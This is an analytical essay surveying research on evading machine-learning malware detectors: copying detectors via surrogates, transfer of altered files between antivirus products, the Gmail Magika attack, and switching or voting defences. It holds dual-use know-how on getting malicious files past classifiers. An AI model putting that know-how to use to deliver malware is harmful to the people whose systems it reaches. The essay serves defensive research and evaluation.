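An attacker who can't inspect a detector can train a surrogate on its outputs. The 2014 paper by Vorobeychik and Li begins with a theorem that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently learn a near-perfect copy of it.

### Copying a single detector

The defender picks its detector from a class of functions, such as all linear detectors over a given list of features. The class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability and for any mix of files and labels, get close to the lowest error that any function in the class achieves. The examples and computing time the algorithm needs must grow at most polynomially as the requirements on closeness and probability get stricter.

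Suppose the defender used such an algorithm to train detector A. The attacker collects ordinary files, labels them with A's answers, and runs the same algorithm on them. One function in the class, A itself, fits these labels perfectly, so the lowest achievable error is zero. With enough answers, the attacker can make the share of ordinary files on which the copy disagrees with A as small as they like.

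The argument doesn't depend on A's accuracy. The attacker copies A's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so the guarantee is the same whether A misclassifies 1% of files or 20%.

Vorobeychik and Li conclude that copying is easy in practice, since any defender needs an efficient learning algorithm. This slightly overstates the result, because the theorem requires an algorithm that works for any mix of files and labels, whereas a defender only needs one that works on its own data. The guarantee that the copy matches A also covers only ordinary files, so the two may differ on files altered to cross A's boundary.

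### Copying a company that switches

If the company uses A with probability p and B otherwise, the same file can get different answers, and no single function can match them all. An attacker with a perfect copy of A predicts the company's answer wrongly when the lot falls on B and B disagrees with A, which happens with probability (1 − p)Δ. A perfect copy of B is wrong with probability pΔ. Vorobeychik and Li prove that the attacker can do no better than the smaller of the two, so the copying error is

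Δ · min(p, 1 − p).

In the example of two detectors and 1,000 files, where Δ = 6%, the copying error is 3% if the company uses each detector half the time and 1.8% if it uses A 70% of the time. With more than two classifiers, the corresponding formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

Accuracy does matter for copying. Because Δ is at most ε1 + ε2, the copying error can't exceed the average error rate at equal odds. If both detectors err on 1% of files, the attacker can predict at least 99% of the company's answers.

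A high copying error can still give a false sense of security. The attacker in the example mispredicts 3% of answers even if its copy of A is perfect, because it can't predict the coin. But it might submit the same file repeatedly. If A and B disagree about a file and the company tosses a fresh coin each time, the probability that ten submissions all get the same answer is only 1 in 512. The attacker could therefore find out where the detectors disagree and use those disagreements to learn about both. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker, who fits a single function to the answers, doesn't try this.

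The rule described earlier, for a company that gives a weight β to being hard to copy, is their Theorem 3.1. It follows from the formula for copying error. With B the more accurate detector, the company maximises

βΔ · min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β)(pε1 + (1 − p)ε2).

As p rises from 0 to 1/2, this quantity changes at the constant rate βΔ − (1 − β)(ε1 − ε2), and above 1/2 it can only fall. It is therefore highest at equal odds (p = 1/2) if that rate is positive, and with B alone (p = 0) if the rate is negative.

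Dividing both detectors' error rates and Δ by the same factor doesn't change this decision. For example, if error rates of 5% and 2% and a Δ of 6% all shrink tenfold, the threshold for β stays at 1/3, but the largest possible copying error falls from 3% to 0.3%.

### The Enron experiments

Vorobeychik and Li tested copying on emails from the Enron collection, using two common spam-filtering methods, naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. They trained a filter, had it label a sample of emails, and trained a copy on those labels with the same method. They varied the number of emails used to train the original and the number available to the attacker.

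The results broadly agreed with the theorem, but copying worked much better for the SVM than for naive Bayes. Vorobeychik and Li attribute this largely to the SVM being the more effective method, and point out that a good learning algorithm helps the attacker as well as the defender. Another possible reason is that naive Bayes weighs each feature separately, so it may miss a perfect fit even when one exists. The comparison therefore reflects the learning method more than the accuracy of the filter being copied. An attacker could also use a different method from the defender's, but Vorobeychik and Li didn't test this.

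They then split the features into two halves, trained a filter on each, and switched between the filters with equal probability. This made copying considerably less accurate when the filters had little training data, but the benefit faded as the training data grew. Their explanation is that filters trained on few emails make more mistakes and so differ more, while well-trained filters classify emails almost identically despite using different features. By the formula, the copying error at equal odds is Δ/2, so it shrinks as the filters become more alike. The experiment measured only how well the attacker could predict labels on ordinary mail, not whether a copy could help get spam past a filter.

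### Searching for disagreements

An attacker with a good model of its own may not need to alter any inputs. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a defender whose model is 99% accurate and an attacker with an unrelated model that is 99.9% accurate. The attacker runs both models on many inputs and keeps those on which they disagree.

Suppose there are two labels, the defender's model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the attacker's is wrong on 0.1%, and their mistakes are independent. Then only the defender's model is wrong on 1% × 99.9% = 0.999% of inputs, and only the attacker's is wrong on 99% × 0.1% = 0.099%. The models disagree on about 1.1% of inputs, and in about 10 of every 11 disagreements the defender's model is the one that is wrong. Without its own model, the attacker would have to check about 100 inputs itself to find each of the defender's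 mistakes.

A more accurate defender is harder to exploit by looking for inputs on which its model and the attacker's disagree. If the defender's model erred on 0.01% of inputs and the attacker's still erred on 0.1%, only about 1 disagreement in 11 would be the defender's mistake. Copying the defender's model doesn't help either, because a perfect copy never disagrees with the original.

Correlated errors change the search in two ways. Write εD and εA for the error rates of the defender's and the attacker's models, and b for the share of inputs on which both err. The share of disagreements that are the defender's mistakes is

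(εD − b)/(εD + εA − 2b).

The search can find only a fraction (εD − b)/εD of the defender's mistakes, because the shared ones never show up as disagreements. The table gives both figures for a defender that errs on 1% of inputs.

| Attacker's model errs on | Both err on | Disagreements that are the defender's mistakes | Defender's mistakes that the search can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% (independent) | 91% | 99.9% |
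| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.01% (independent) | 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 50% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.02% (independent) | 33% | 98% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 14% | 20% |

Correlation between the two models' mistakes makes each disagreement a more reliable sign of a mistake by the defender's model if the attacker's model is better, and a less reliable sign if it is worse. An attacker who trains on the same kind of data as a security company will probably end up with a worse model that shares many of the company's mistakes, as in the last row.

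In the comments, Gurkenglas objected that the argument, or its assumption of uncorrelated models, proves too much. A perfect cat detector would beat one that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats, but Gurkenglas did not consider those close-ups adversarial examples, because they are far from any image an attacker would likely start from. John_Maxwell replied that his definition of an adversarial example includes any input an attacker deliberately uses to make a classifier err.

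Vorobeychik and Li's targeted attacker also needs only some input that the defender gets wrong, so the reply fits their model. But the objection matters for malware, because an attacker usually has a particular program to deliver, and someone else's malware that the defender misses may not do the same job. The search is also reliable only among ordinary inputs, because neither classifier's accuracy is much evidence of how it handles strange ones.

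### Does accuracy make one classifier fragile?

A separate dispute is whether making a single classifier as accurate as possible makes it easier to disrupt. This question doesn't depend on how similar the classifier is to others.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, study classifiers that decide which of two known distributions a single number came from. Each classifier is a set of cut points on the number line. Its sensitivity is how fast its accuracy changes when an attacker shifts the distribution parameter, such as a mean, that has the largest effect. They prove that, under mild conditions, some small change to the cut points of the most accurate classifier always lowers its sensitivity. This change can't improve accuracy and usually reduces it.

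One example compares the most accurate classifier with one that is about 40% less sensitive. One class has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and the other has mean 9 and standard deviation 4.

| Data | Most accurate classifier | Less sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanipulated | 78.91% | 77.66% |
| Second class more spread out | 68.57% | 69.47% |
| Classes closer together and more spread out | 68.08% | 69.39% |

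The less sensitive classifier loses 1.25 percentage points on ordinary data, but gains 0.90 points under the first kind of manipulation and 1.31 under the second. It is the better choice overall only if more than about 58% of the data is manipulated in the first way, or about 49% in the second. This attack is indiscriminate because it shifts a whole class of inputs, and the theorem doesn't cover a single file made to target one company.

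The theorem also assumes the data are fixed. Al Makdah and colleagues show that when the two classes are further apart, the most accurate classifier becomes both more accurate and less sensitive. For two bell curves with the same spread, moving the means from two to four standard deviations apart raises accuracy from 84% to 98% and cuts sensitivity by more than three quarters. The developer of a malware detector could therefore improve both by finding features that better separate malicious from harmless files, but would face the trade-off if they only moved the threshold.

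Tsipras and colleagues gave a well-known argument for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose one sturdy feature gives the right label 90% of the time and the attacker can't change it. A hundred weak features each lean towards the right label by only 0.3 standard deviations, but their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. If the attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.6 standard deviations, the average is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature stays at 90%.

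A more sophisticated classifier can't avoid this. After the shift, the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, so a classifier that relies on them enough to be much more than 90% accurate must misclassify inputs when those features change. In this example, any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 9% accurate under attack.

The trade-off arises because the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real classes may be too far apart to overlap in this way. If any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest known example can label them all correctly, even after any change smaller than r. They found that the classes in several standard image collections are separated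 by more than the changes that attacks usually make. The loss of accuracy seen in practice would then come from current training methods, although showing that a better classifier exists doesn't provide a way to train it.

It is unclear how much this helps malware detectors. Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the changes to the image small, but someone altering malware only has to keep the program working and can add a lot of harmless content. For this to help, malicious and benign files would have to stay separated even under changes that large.

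### What does robust training cost a malware detector?

The most accurate detector can also be the most robust. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files for *EXE-Bench*. They set the threshold at a false positive rate of 1%, except for models with a certified defence, which guarantees that small changes to a file won't alter the decision. The F1 score below combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The robustness score measures how much altered malware a detector still catches as the attacker changes more of each file, and the best possible score is 1.

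| Detector | F1 on ordinary files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT (decision trees on expert-chosen features) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv (neural network on raw bytes) | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| BBDnn (neural network on the first 100 KB) | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 (treats the file as an image) | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Detectors with nearly the same accuracy therefore range from very fragile to fairly robust. The decision trees' result fits the idea that better features can improve both accuracy and robustness. BBDnn's score may overstate its robustness, since Ponte and colleagues note that the attacks added much of their content outside the part of the file it reads.

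Certified defences had mixed effects. One lowered the F1 score of a network called NGramConv from 0.98 to 0.93 and raised its robustness only from 0.06 to 0.15. The same defence made BBDnn slightly less accurate and reduced its robustness sharply, to 0.58. It improved both scores for a third network, which had trained poorly without it. The researchers left out adversarial training because it would have taken too long.

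Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured the loss in performance from adversarial training at fixed false positive rates. They used a Windows malware detector updated each month with a small number of newly labelled files. One attack, PGD, changes the detector's numerical input directly and assumes full knowledge of the model. The other, MalGuise, edits the program itself while keeping it working, and uses only the detector's scores. The table averages results over five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

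| Adversarial training | Unaltered malware detected | Success of strong PGD attack | Success of MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Weak PGD (three versions) | 66.6–69.0% | 75.9–99.9% | 11.6–15.0% |
| Strong PGD (three versions) | 57.5–60.1% | 12.1–79.5% | 10.2–14.8% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

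Training against the strong PGD attack reduced detection by 10 to 13 percentage points. Training against MalGuise barely reduced detection when the researchers altered only the recent malware, but reduced it by 39 points when they altered the older malware too. In the second case, altered files replaced the originals throughout the training set, so the detector trained on little unaltered malware. A developer could avoid at least some of that loss by keeping the originals. *One Detector Fits All (2025)*, which studies malicious software packages, likewise reports that adding some altered samples improved performance and adding too many reduced it. Its final detectors were trained on 20% of the available altered packages.

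Measurements without a fixed false positive rate are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems (2025)*, a hardened detector called PAD-SMA missed 0.86% of malware but wrongly flagged 7.86% of benign files. Its accuracy was 95.62%, compared with 97.38% for an ordinary neural network. Some of that difference may come from a stricter threshold, which the developer could relax.

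Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered files. *RoMA (2025)* reports that its form of the training improved accuracy both on those files and under attack, although the task was attributing malware to its source rather than detecting it.

### Attackers with narrower aims

Adversarial training usually prepares a classifier for an attacker who gains from any mistake. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that real attackers want particular mistakes, and that defending against every possible mistake lowers accuracy more than necessary. On CIFAR-10, an image classifier reached 93.1% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training, but only 79.8% with standard adversarial training.

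They then trained the classifier only against attackers who want to turn an animal into a vehicle or the reverse. Accuracy on unaltered images was 85.1%, which recovers 5.3 of the 13.3 points lost. Accuracy against those attackers also rose, from 67.4% to 73.4%. But training against attackers who keep the image within its category, such as by turning a dog into a cat, recovered no accuracy on unaltered images. Guessing the attacker's aims wrongly also lowers accuracy. Against an attacker who would accept any mistake, the classifier trained for animal–vehicle swaps was right only 33.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% after standard adversarial training.

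A malware detector has less to gain from this, because a malicious file has only one wrong label. The defender can still assume that attackers want malware to pass as benign, not the reverse, and that they need a program that runs. Training on MalGuise's edits to recent malware makes both assumptions, and it lowered detection by 0.3 points in Li and colleagues' tests, well within the variation between months. On that comparison, preparing for the strong PGD attack lowers detection far more than resisting MalGuise requires. The gain from training on MalGuise's edits was also modest, because MalGuise beat the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tested no other attack that edits working programs.

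## Does malware that evades one detector evade others?

Most of the transfer experiments described so far altered images. The size of the change matters much less for malware. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does its damage. The attacker faces other limits, which affect both how often an attack succeeds and how often it transfers.

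### How malware differs from images

An altered program must still run, and many of its features are discrete. Drebin's features, for example, are ones or zeros, so an attacker can't move one slightly in the direction of a gradient. Features also depend on one another. Li and colleagues note that an Android app must declare the permissions it uses, so deleting a declaration causes an error when the app runs.

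A test that doesn't check whether altered malware still works can count broken files as successful attacks. Song, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced a tool, later known as MAB-Malware, in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Examples for Interpreting Malware Classifiers*. In a later version of the paper, they checked an older tool whose alterations were supposed to leave a file's behavior unchanged. After a single alteration, more than 60% of the files failed to run or behaved differently. With their own tool, the share was under 4%.

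Commercial products also detect malware in layers. A static scanner examines a file without running it, a dynamic one watches what the program does, and some products also consult a server. An attack that gets past the static scanner may therefore still fail. Song and colleagues altered 30 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and ran them against four commercial products. Three prevented all 30 from encrypting anything. The fourth let all 30 encrypt files while the computer was offline, but detected them all once it was online.

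A malware detector must have a very low false positive rate, because nearly all the files it checks are benign. EMBER, a research detector that uses decision trees, catches more than 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate under 1%, and more than 92.99% at a rate under 0.1%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports these figures from EMBER's developers. If a network receives a million files and 1,000 are malicious, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000.

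At the stricter setting, EMBER misses about 7% of malware instead of 1.8%. That setting also moves the decision boundary closer to the malware that EMBER still catches, so alterations of the same size will get more files past EMBER. A transfer test at a loose threshold could therefore make detectors look safer than they are in use.

### The file-type classifier in Gmail

Gmail checks attachments in stages. A fast scan looks for known malware, then classifiers identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of these classifiers is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, Gmail may send the PDF to a scanner that isn't designed to find PDF malware. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would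 be much harder.

Google adopted Magika because it identified files better than the older rules. By Google's account, it improved the F1 score for file types by 12% and allowed specialised scanners to check 11% more files. It correctly identifies 99% of ordinary files, but its designers did not build it to withstand attacks.

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, first assumed an attacker with full access to the model, Magika. This was realistic because Gmail was using the same model that Google had published, so any file that fooled the public copy would also fool Gmail's. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and changing five of them made it misidentify about 90% of the 1,130 test files. When the altered files also had to keep their format, the researchers needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90% across seven common file types. They confirmed that the files in their demonstration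 were still malicious, but did not confirm this for the others.

The researchers also tested the whole pipeline, with Gmail's permission, by sending a malicious PDF to one of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. However, they sent only one file, which they had chosen from those that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and they also had to get it past Gmail's simpler file-type checks. The test shows that such an attack was possible, but not how often it would work.

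The transfer tests used a hypothetical scenario in which Gmail had switched to a private model. The attacker had the public design and training code, and could collect similar training data and train surrogate models. The attacker also knew the defender's training method, except for any secret settings.

An attacker who changed 10 bytes to fool one surrogate model fooled the private model only 35% of the time, even though the two models differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. With direct access to the private model, the attacker would have succeeded at least 90% of the time. The attacker could do nearly as well without that access by training enough surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once.

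Nasr and colleagues tried to make the private model differ from the public one by changing its architecture, changing which bytes it read, and training the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. Each method made attacks developed on a single surrogate model less likely to transfer, but attackers could regain much of their success by training more surrogates. Their success rate against a model that read different bytes rose above 90%. Adversarial training helped only against small changes to the malware and, as with other malware detectors, it reduced accuracy.

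The defence that worked best scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it, using one round of a standard encryption method. The attacker trained 512 surrogates with different keys and changed 50 bytes, but succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be transfers, because changing many bytes at random can also make the model misclassify a file. Google has since deployed this defence in Gmail.

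Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defences can increase the classifier's robustness by 75%, even when the attacker trains many models. They don't define this figure, and it doesn't follow from their other results. A fall in the attacker's success rate from 90% to 20% is 70 percentage points, or 78%, and the attacker could alter a different number of bytes in each case. The 20% success rate at 50 altered bytes is a clearer result. The 75% describes how well Magika resists being fooled about a file's type, and does not mean that Gmail catches 75% more malware.

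### What would switching achieve?

These results allow a test of the 2014 formula. Suppose a company switches randomly, with equal probability, between two versions of Magika that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. A file with 10 bytes altered to fool one version fools the other 35% of the time. The transfer rate t is about 35% if the direct attack always works, and at most 39% if it works 90% of the time. The expected error under random switching, (1 + t)/2, is therefore between 67% and 70%.

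Vorobeychik and Li's formula, 1 − Δ/2, depends on Δ, the rate at which the two models disagree on ordinary files, which Nasr and colleagues don't report. But Δ can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. Magika errs on about 1% of files, and the researchers required even surrogates with a different architecture to be at least 95% accurate. Assuming the second version is at least that accurate, Δ is at most 6% and the formula predicts an error rate of at least 97%. It overestimates the attacker's success by more than 25 percentage points.

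The formula is more accurate for an attacker who trains many surrogates, but for a different reason. That attacker looks for a file that fools every model of this kind, so switching models hardly helps. The transfer rate between the same two models can therefore be low or high depending on how much work the attacker does, even though their accuracy and disagreement on ordinary files stay the same.

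### Transfer between antivirus products

Song and colleagues measured transfer between actual malware detectors. They tested EMBER, the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, and four leading commercial products, which they named only AV1 to AV4. For each product, they altered each of 1,000 malicious files until it got past the static scanner or they ran out of attempts. They succeeded against the commercial scanners in 24.3% to 41.9% of cases.

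Few of the altered files got past a second detector. The highest rate was 16.55%, for files built against AV3 and tested on AV1. Files built against the other three commercial products got past AV4 between 8.76% and 14.49% of the time, but files built against AV4 got past those three only 1.32% to 8.81% of the time. No file built against ClamAV, AV1 or AV4 got past EMBER. Song and colleagues infer that ClamAV, AV1 and AV4 rely little on machine learning in their static scanners, or use it very differently from EMBER.

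At the highest of these rates, a company that switched randomly between AV3 and AV1 with equal odds would let through about 58% of the files that were built for AV3 and beat it. The 2014 formula would give the same answer only if the two products disagreed on 83% of ordinary files, which is implausible for two leading products. Song and colleagues' attack failed on most files, so the share of all malware that got through would be much lower than 58%.

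Song and colleagues removed alterations one at a time to find out which feature had mattered, and found that all four commercial products were sensitive to the number of sections in a program file. This number is easy to change without affecting what the program does. Products that rely on it will tend to fail on the same altered files, which could explain some of the transfer.

Transfer was low even though all four products relied on the same fragile feature, partly because they also relied on other features to different degrees. For example, AV2 and AV3 were more sensitive than AV1 and AV4 to changes in the overall mix of data in a file. The attack method probably also kept transfer low. It stripped each altered file down to the changes needed to beat one product, like an attacker in the linear example who stops as soon as the file crosses A's boundary. The discarded changes might have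 helped against another product.

The matrix doesn't show whether more accurate detectors are more exposed to transfer. More files transferred to AV4 than to any other detector, and it caught 93.6% of the unaltered malware. But accuracy also depends on the false positive rate, which can't be measured here because all of the test files were malicious. If anything, the direction of transfer is the opposite of what the 2014 argument would suggest. If the earlier pattern for ordinary mistakes applies here, AV4 would be the less accurate product in each of its pairs, because more files transferred to it than from it.

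Ordinary misses could also explain some of the transfer to AV4. AV4 misses 6.4% of unaltered malware, so it will probably miss some altered malware regardless of which product that malware was built to evade. If the transfer test included files that AV4 already missed, the 8.76% rate might include little real transfer. A cleaner test would use only malware that both products catch before it is altered.

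### Newer tools and tests

Training a tool to evade one detector can make it worse at evading others. Košťál and Jureček describe AMG, which learns by trial and error which alterations get a file past a detector. Its developers reported that after training against EMBER, it evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time, but evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, 11.41% of the time and commercial products 2.31% of the time on average. A version that chose alterations at random evaded the commercial products 11.65% of the time, about five times as often.

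An older tool, Gym-malware, gave a similar result. On one collection of malware, its trained version reduced the median number of antivirus products flagging a file from 54 out of 65 to 26, while random alterations reduced it to 16. In both cases, the tool had apparently learned what worked against a particular detector, and much of what it learned didn't work against others.

An evasion rate can include files that the detector would have missed anyway, as a dataset built by Košťál and Jureček shows. They altered tens of thousands of malicious files with several tools and report that 98.35% of the files in one part of the dataset evaded EMBER. But EMBER caught only 42.1% of the original malware from which they made that part, and they kept the files it had missed. The 98.35% may therefore include many files that would have evaded EMBER without being altered.

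In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report higher transfer. They trained a neural network to imitate a random forest of decision trees, using a sample from EMBER's 2018 data. They then altered inputs to fool the network and tested them on the forest. An attack that made a single large change caused errors up to 52.9% of the time, while one that built up the change in ten steps caused them up to 45.2% of the time. They think the ten-step attack adapted too closely to the network, which fits the results for AMG and Gym-malware.

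These figures are weak evidence about real malware, though. Alevcan and colleagues altered lists of 30 numbers rather than working files, and about half of the inputs represented benign files. Their success rate also includes errors the forest would have made without the attack. The rate peaked at 52.9%, but the forest was wrong about 11.8% of unaltered inputs, so the attack added only about 41 percentage points.

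Alevcan and colleagues also report a transferability score of up to 0.8, which is the attack's success rate against the forest divided by its success rate against the surrogate. This score isn't t, because it doesn't measure whether the same inputs fooled both. The scores also seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. They imply that the surrogate was fooled about 66% of the time at every size of change, but the paper describes that rate as rising with larger changes.

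### When antivirus products miss the same files

Antivirus products also miss malware that wasn't tailored to evade them. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues compared how 32 products handled 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers collected over 178 days. Their analysis suggested that using more than one product could detect significantly more malware. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from simulations, in which the best number of scanners was three to seven.

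Such gains are possible only if the products miss different files. They are therefore evidence about the joint error rate b, but not about the transfer rate t, because an attacker who tailors a file to one product might change something that a second product ignores, or something that both rely on.

Products from different brands may also share technology. *MalDICT* (2023), which presents several malware datasets, identifies 11 antivirus products that use the BitDefender engine to some extent, often alongside their own detection methods. Other products have the same owner. *ClarAVy* (2025) describes a tool that labels a malicious file by combining the verdicts of many products. The tool counts related products that agree as one vote. Both papers add that other causes of the correlations between products are poorly understood.

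A file that gets past a shared engine may therefore get past that part of every product that licenses the engine. In transfer tests that count the products on VirusTotal, a weakness in one engine could appear as evasion of 11 products. Song and colleagues didn't name their four commercial products, so readers can't check whether any of them shared an engine.

Some vendors also copy each other's verdicts. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes a study in which researchers rescanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year. They found five groups of products that tended to change their verdicts at similar times, and concluded that copying was widespread. An earlier study of 734,000 programs and about 80 products found strong correlations within some groups but no overall consensus.

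Copying between products makes test results depend on when the test is run. A product that at first misses an altered file may start to flag it after a rival does, without having become any better at recognising such files. The file could therefore evade both products on the first day and neither a month later. Some of the later verdicts on the 6,315 initially missed files in EMBER2024 may also be copies.

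Detectors can also share a blind spot because of their training data. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) uses "transferability" to mean how well a detector works on a different collection of files, not whether an attack carries over. Detectors trained without a collection of heavily obfuscated malware, whose code had been disguised, did much worse on that collection. Adding it to the training data made them worse on another large collection. Malware writers usually obfuscate code to get past scanners in general, so obfuscation is closer to an indiscriminate attack than to a file made for one company.

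## Can dissimilar detectors limit the damage, and at what cost?

A company with two detectors can run both on every file, rather than choosing one at random, and block any file that either one flags. This any-flag rule, also called veto voting, stops every file that evades only one detector, but it produces both detectors' false alarms. With three detectors, the company could use a majority vote instead.

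Suppose each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files, independently of the others, and a file built to beat one detector has a 40% chance of beating each other detector (t = 0.4). For the table, suppose also that the attack always beats the detector it targets, that switching picks each detector with equal probability, and that transfer to a second detector is independent of transfer to a third.

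| Arrangement | Success of a file built for one detector | False alarms on 10 million benign files |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 100% | 10,000 |
| Two, random switching | 70% | 10,000 |
| Two, any-flag | 40% | 19,990 |
| Three, random switching | 60% | 10,000 |
| Three, any-flag | 16% | 29,970 |
| Three, majority vote | 64% | 30 |

With two detectors, the any-flag rule reduces the attacker's success from 70% to 40% and doubles the false alarms. Majority voting almost eliminates false alarms, but it protects slightly less well than switching among the same three detectors, because an attacker who has beaten one detector needs to beat only one of the other two.

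A fairer comparison would give every arrangement the same number of false alarms. To get back to 10,000, each detector in the any-flag pair would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, at which it misses more malware and is easier to evade. The three voting detectors could each run at about 1.8%. This would narrow the gap between the two rules by an amount that depends on the detectors. These figures also assume that the detectors' false alarms are independent. If the detectors all wrongly flagged exactly the same files, the any-flag rule would add no false alarms and voting would remove none.

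Neither switching nor the any-flag rule stops a file that beats both detectors. Suppose an attacker who knows both detectors can build such a file with probability c, and can otherwise always beat one of them. The attacker then succeeds with probability c under the any-flag rule and (1 + c)/2 under switching. If c is 90%, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time under the any-flag rule and 95% under switching, so the second detector helps little under either. The 40% in the table therefore applies to an attacker who builds the file for one detector and hopes that it transfers to the other.

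### Attacking a whole set of classifiers

Perdomo and Singer studied the attacker who knows every classifier in the set but not which one the defender will use. Let x be an input, v a change to it within some size limit, and q a rule for drawing v at random. Let ℓ be 1 if classifier i mislabels x + v and 0 otherwise. The optimal attack is the q that achieves

max over q of min over i of E[ℓ(i, x + v)],

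where E is the average over the random draw. In other words, the attacker wants the highest success rate that it can guarantee whichever classifier the defender picks.

The attacker may need to randomize for the same reason as the defender. Suppose one change fools only A, another fools only B, and no permitted change fools both. An attacker who always uses the same change fails whenever the defender picks the classifier it doesn't fool. Choosing between the two changes with equal probability gives the attacker a 50% chance of success whichever classifier the defender picks.

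A more obvious approach is to average the classifiers' scores and attack the average, but this can fail badly. Suppose three detectors each flag a file when their score is positive, and the attack moves their scores to +1, +1 and −3. The average is negative, so the attack has beaten the average, but two of the three detectors still flag the file. Perdomo and Singer point out that a classifier also keeps contributing to the average after it has been beaten, so the search may keep pushing against it instead of working on the others.

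They tested these attacks on five linear classifiers of handwritten digits and on five networks trained on ImageNet. Each set of five was tested on 100 images that all five classified correctly. During training, each digit classifier saw only a random quarter of the pixels. The table converts the reported accuracies into attack success rates. For an attack that makes one change per image, the average success rate across the five is the rate expected against a defender who switches among them at equal odds. The share of images that fooled all five is the success rate expected under the any-flag rule, if a single correct classifier were enough to stop the attack.

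| Attack | Digits, average success | Digits, all five fooled | ImageNet, average success | ImageNet, all five fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on one classifier | 20% | 0% | 29.8% | 1% |
| Attack on the average | 68.6% | 45% | 73.8% | 45% |
| One change aimed at all five | 88% | 70% | 83.8% | 64% |

The five digit classifiers were about as dissimilar as a defender could hope for. Attacks on one had a success rate of 20%, or one classifier in five, so they apparently never transferred to another. Yet for 70% of the images, a single change of the same size fooled all five. That share depends on the size of the change, which Perdomo and Singer set between the smallest and largest distances from the images to the decision boundaries.

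When the attacker drew the change at random, the guaranteed success rate on the digits rose from 70% to 83.2%. The defender's average error would then have been at least 83.2% whatever odds the defender chose, even with different odds for every image.

Perdomo and Singer also proved that a closely related problem is NP-complete when the number of classifiers grows with the number of features, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a given total. The numbers become the probabilities of using each classifier. Each classifier depends on a different feature, so the attacker can fool any subset of them, and the damage is the sum of that subset's probabilities.

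A defender shouldn't rely on this result. It concerns finding a change that does a specified amount of damage, and in the cases the proof constructs, a change that fools every classifier is easy to find. Perdomo and Singer also show that finding the optimal attack on a fixed number of linear classifiers takes only polynomial time. With five classifiers and two labels, there are at most 32 combinations of answers to check. If some permitted change fools every linear classifier, a standard optimisation method will get arbitrarily close to it, however many classifiers there are. Perdomo and Singer have no such guarantees for neural networks, but the ImageNet results suggest that the attacker doesn't need them.

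### Do switching defences work on malware?

Security researchers call a system that keeps changing its configuration a moving target defence. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, designed one for malware detection. They began with decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, some with adversarial training or other defences. They gave each model a score at every attack intensity, meaning the share of inputs that are attacks:

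accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate.

AUC measures how well a model ranks malicious files above benign ones. One version of StratDef keeps the five highest-scoring models at each intensity. Another version, Variety, keeps the best model of each type, on the theory that attacks transfer less between different types. The score gives equal weight to a one-point change in accuracy and a one-point change in the false positive rate, which is lenient on false positives for a detector that will mostly see benign files.

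StratDef then sets the probability of using each model. A game-theoretic version calculates these probabilities from how often each set of attack files evaded each model, so they reflect measured transfer. A simpler version ranks the models by score and makes the probabilities proportional to rank, so four models would get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Rashid and Such included equal probabilities as a baseline.

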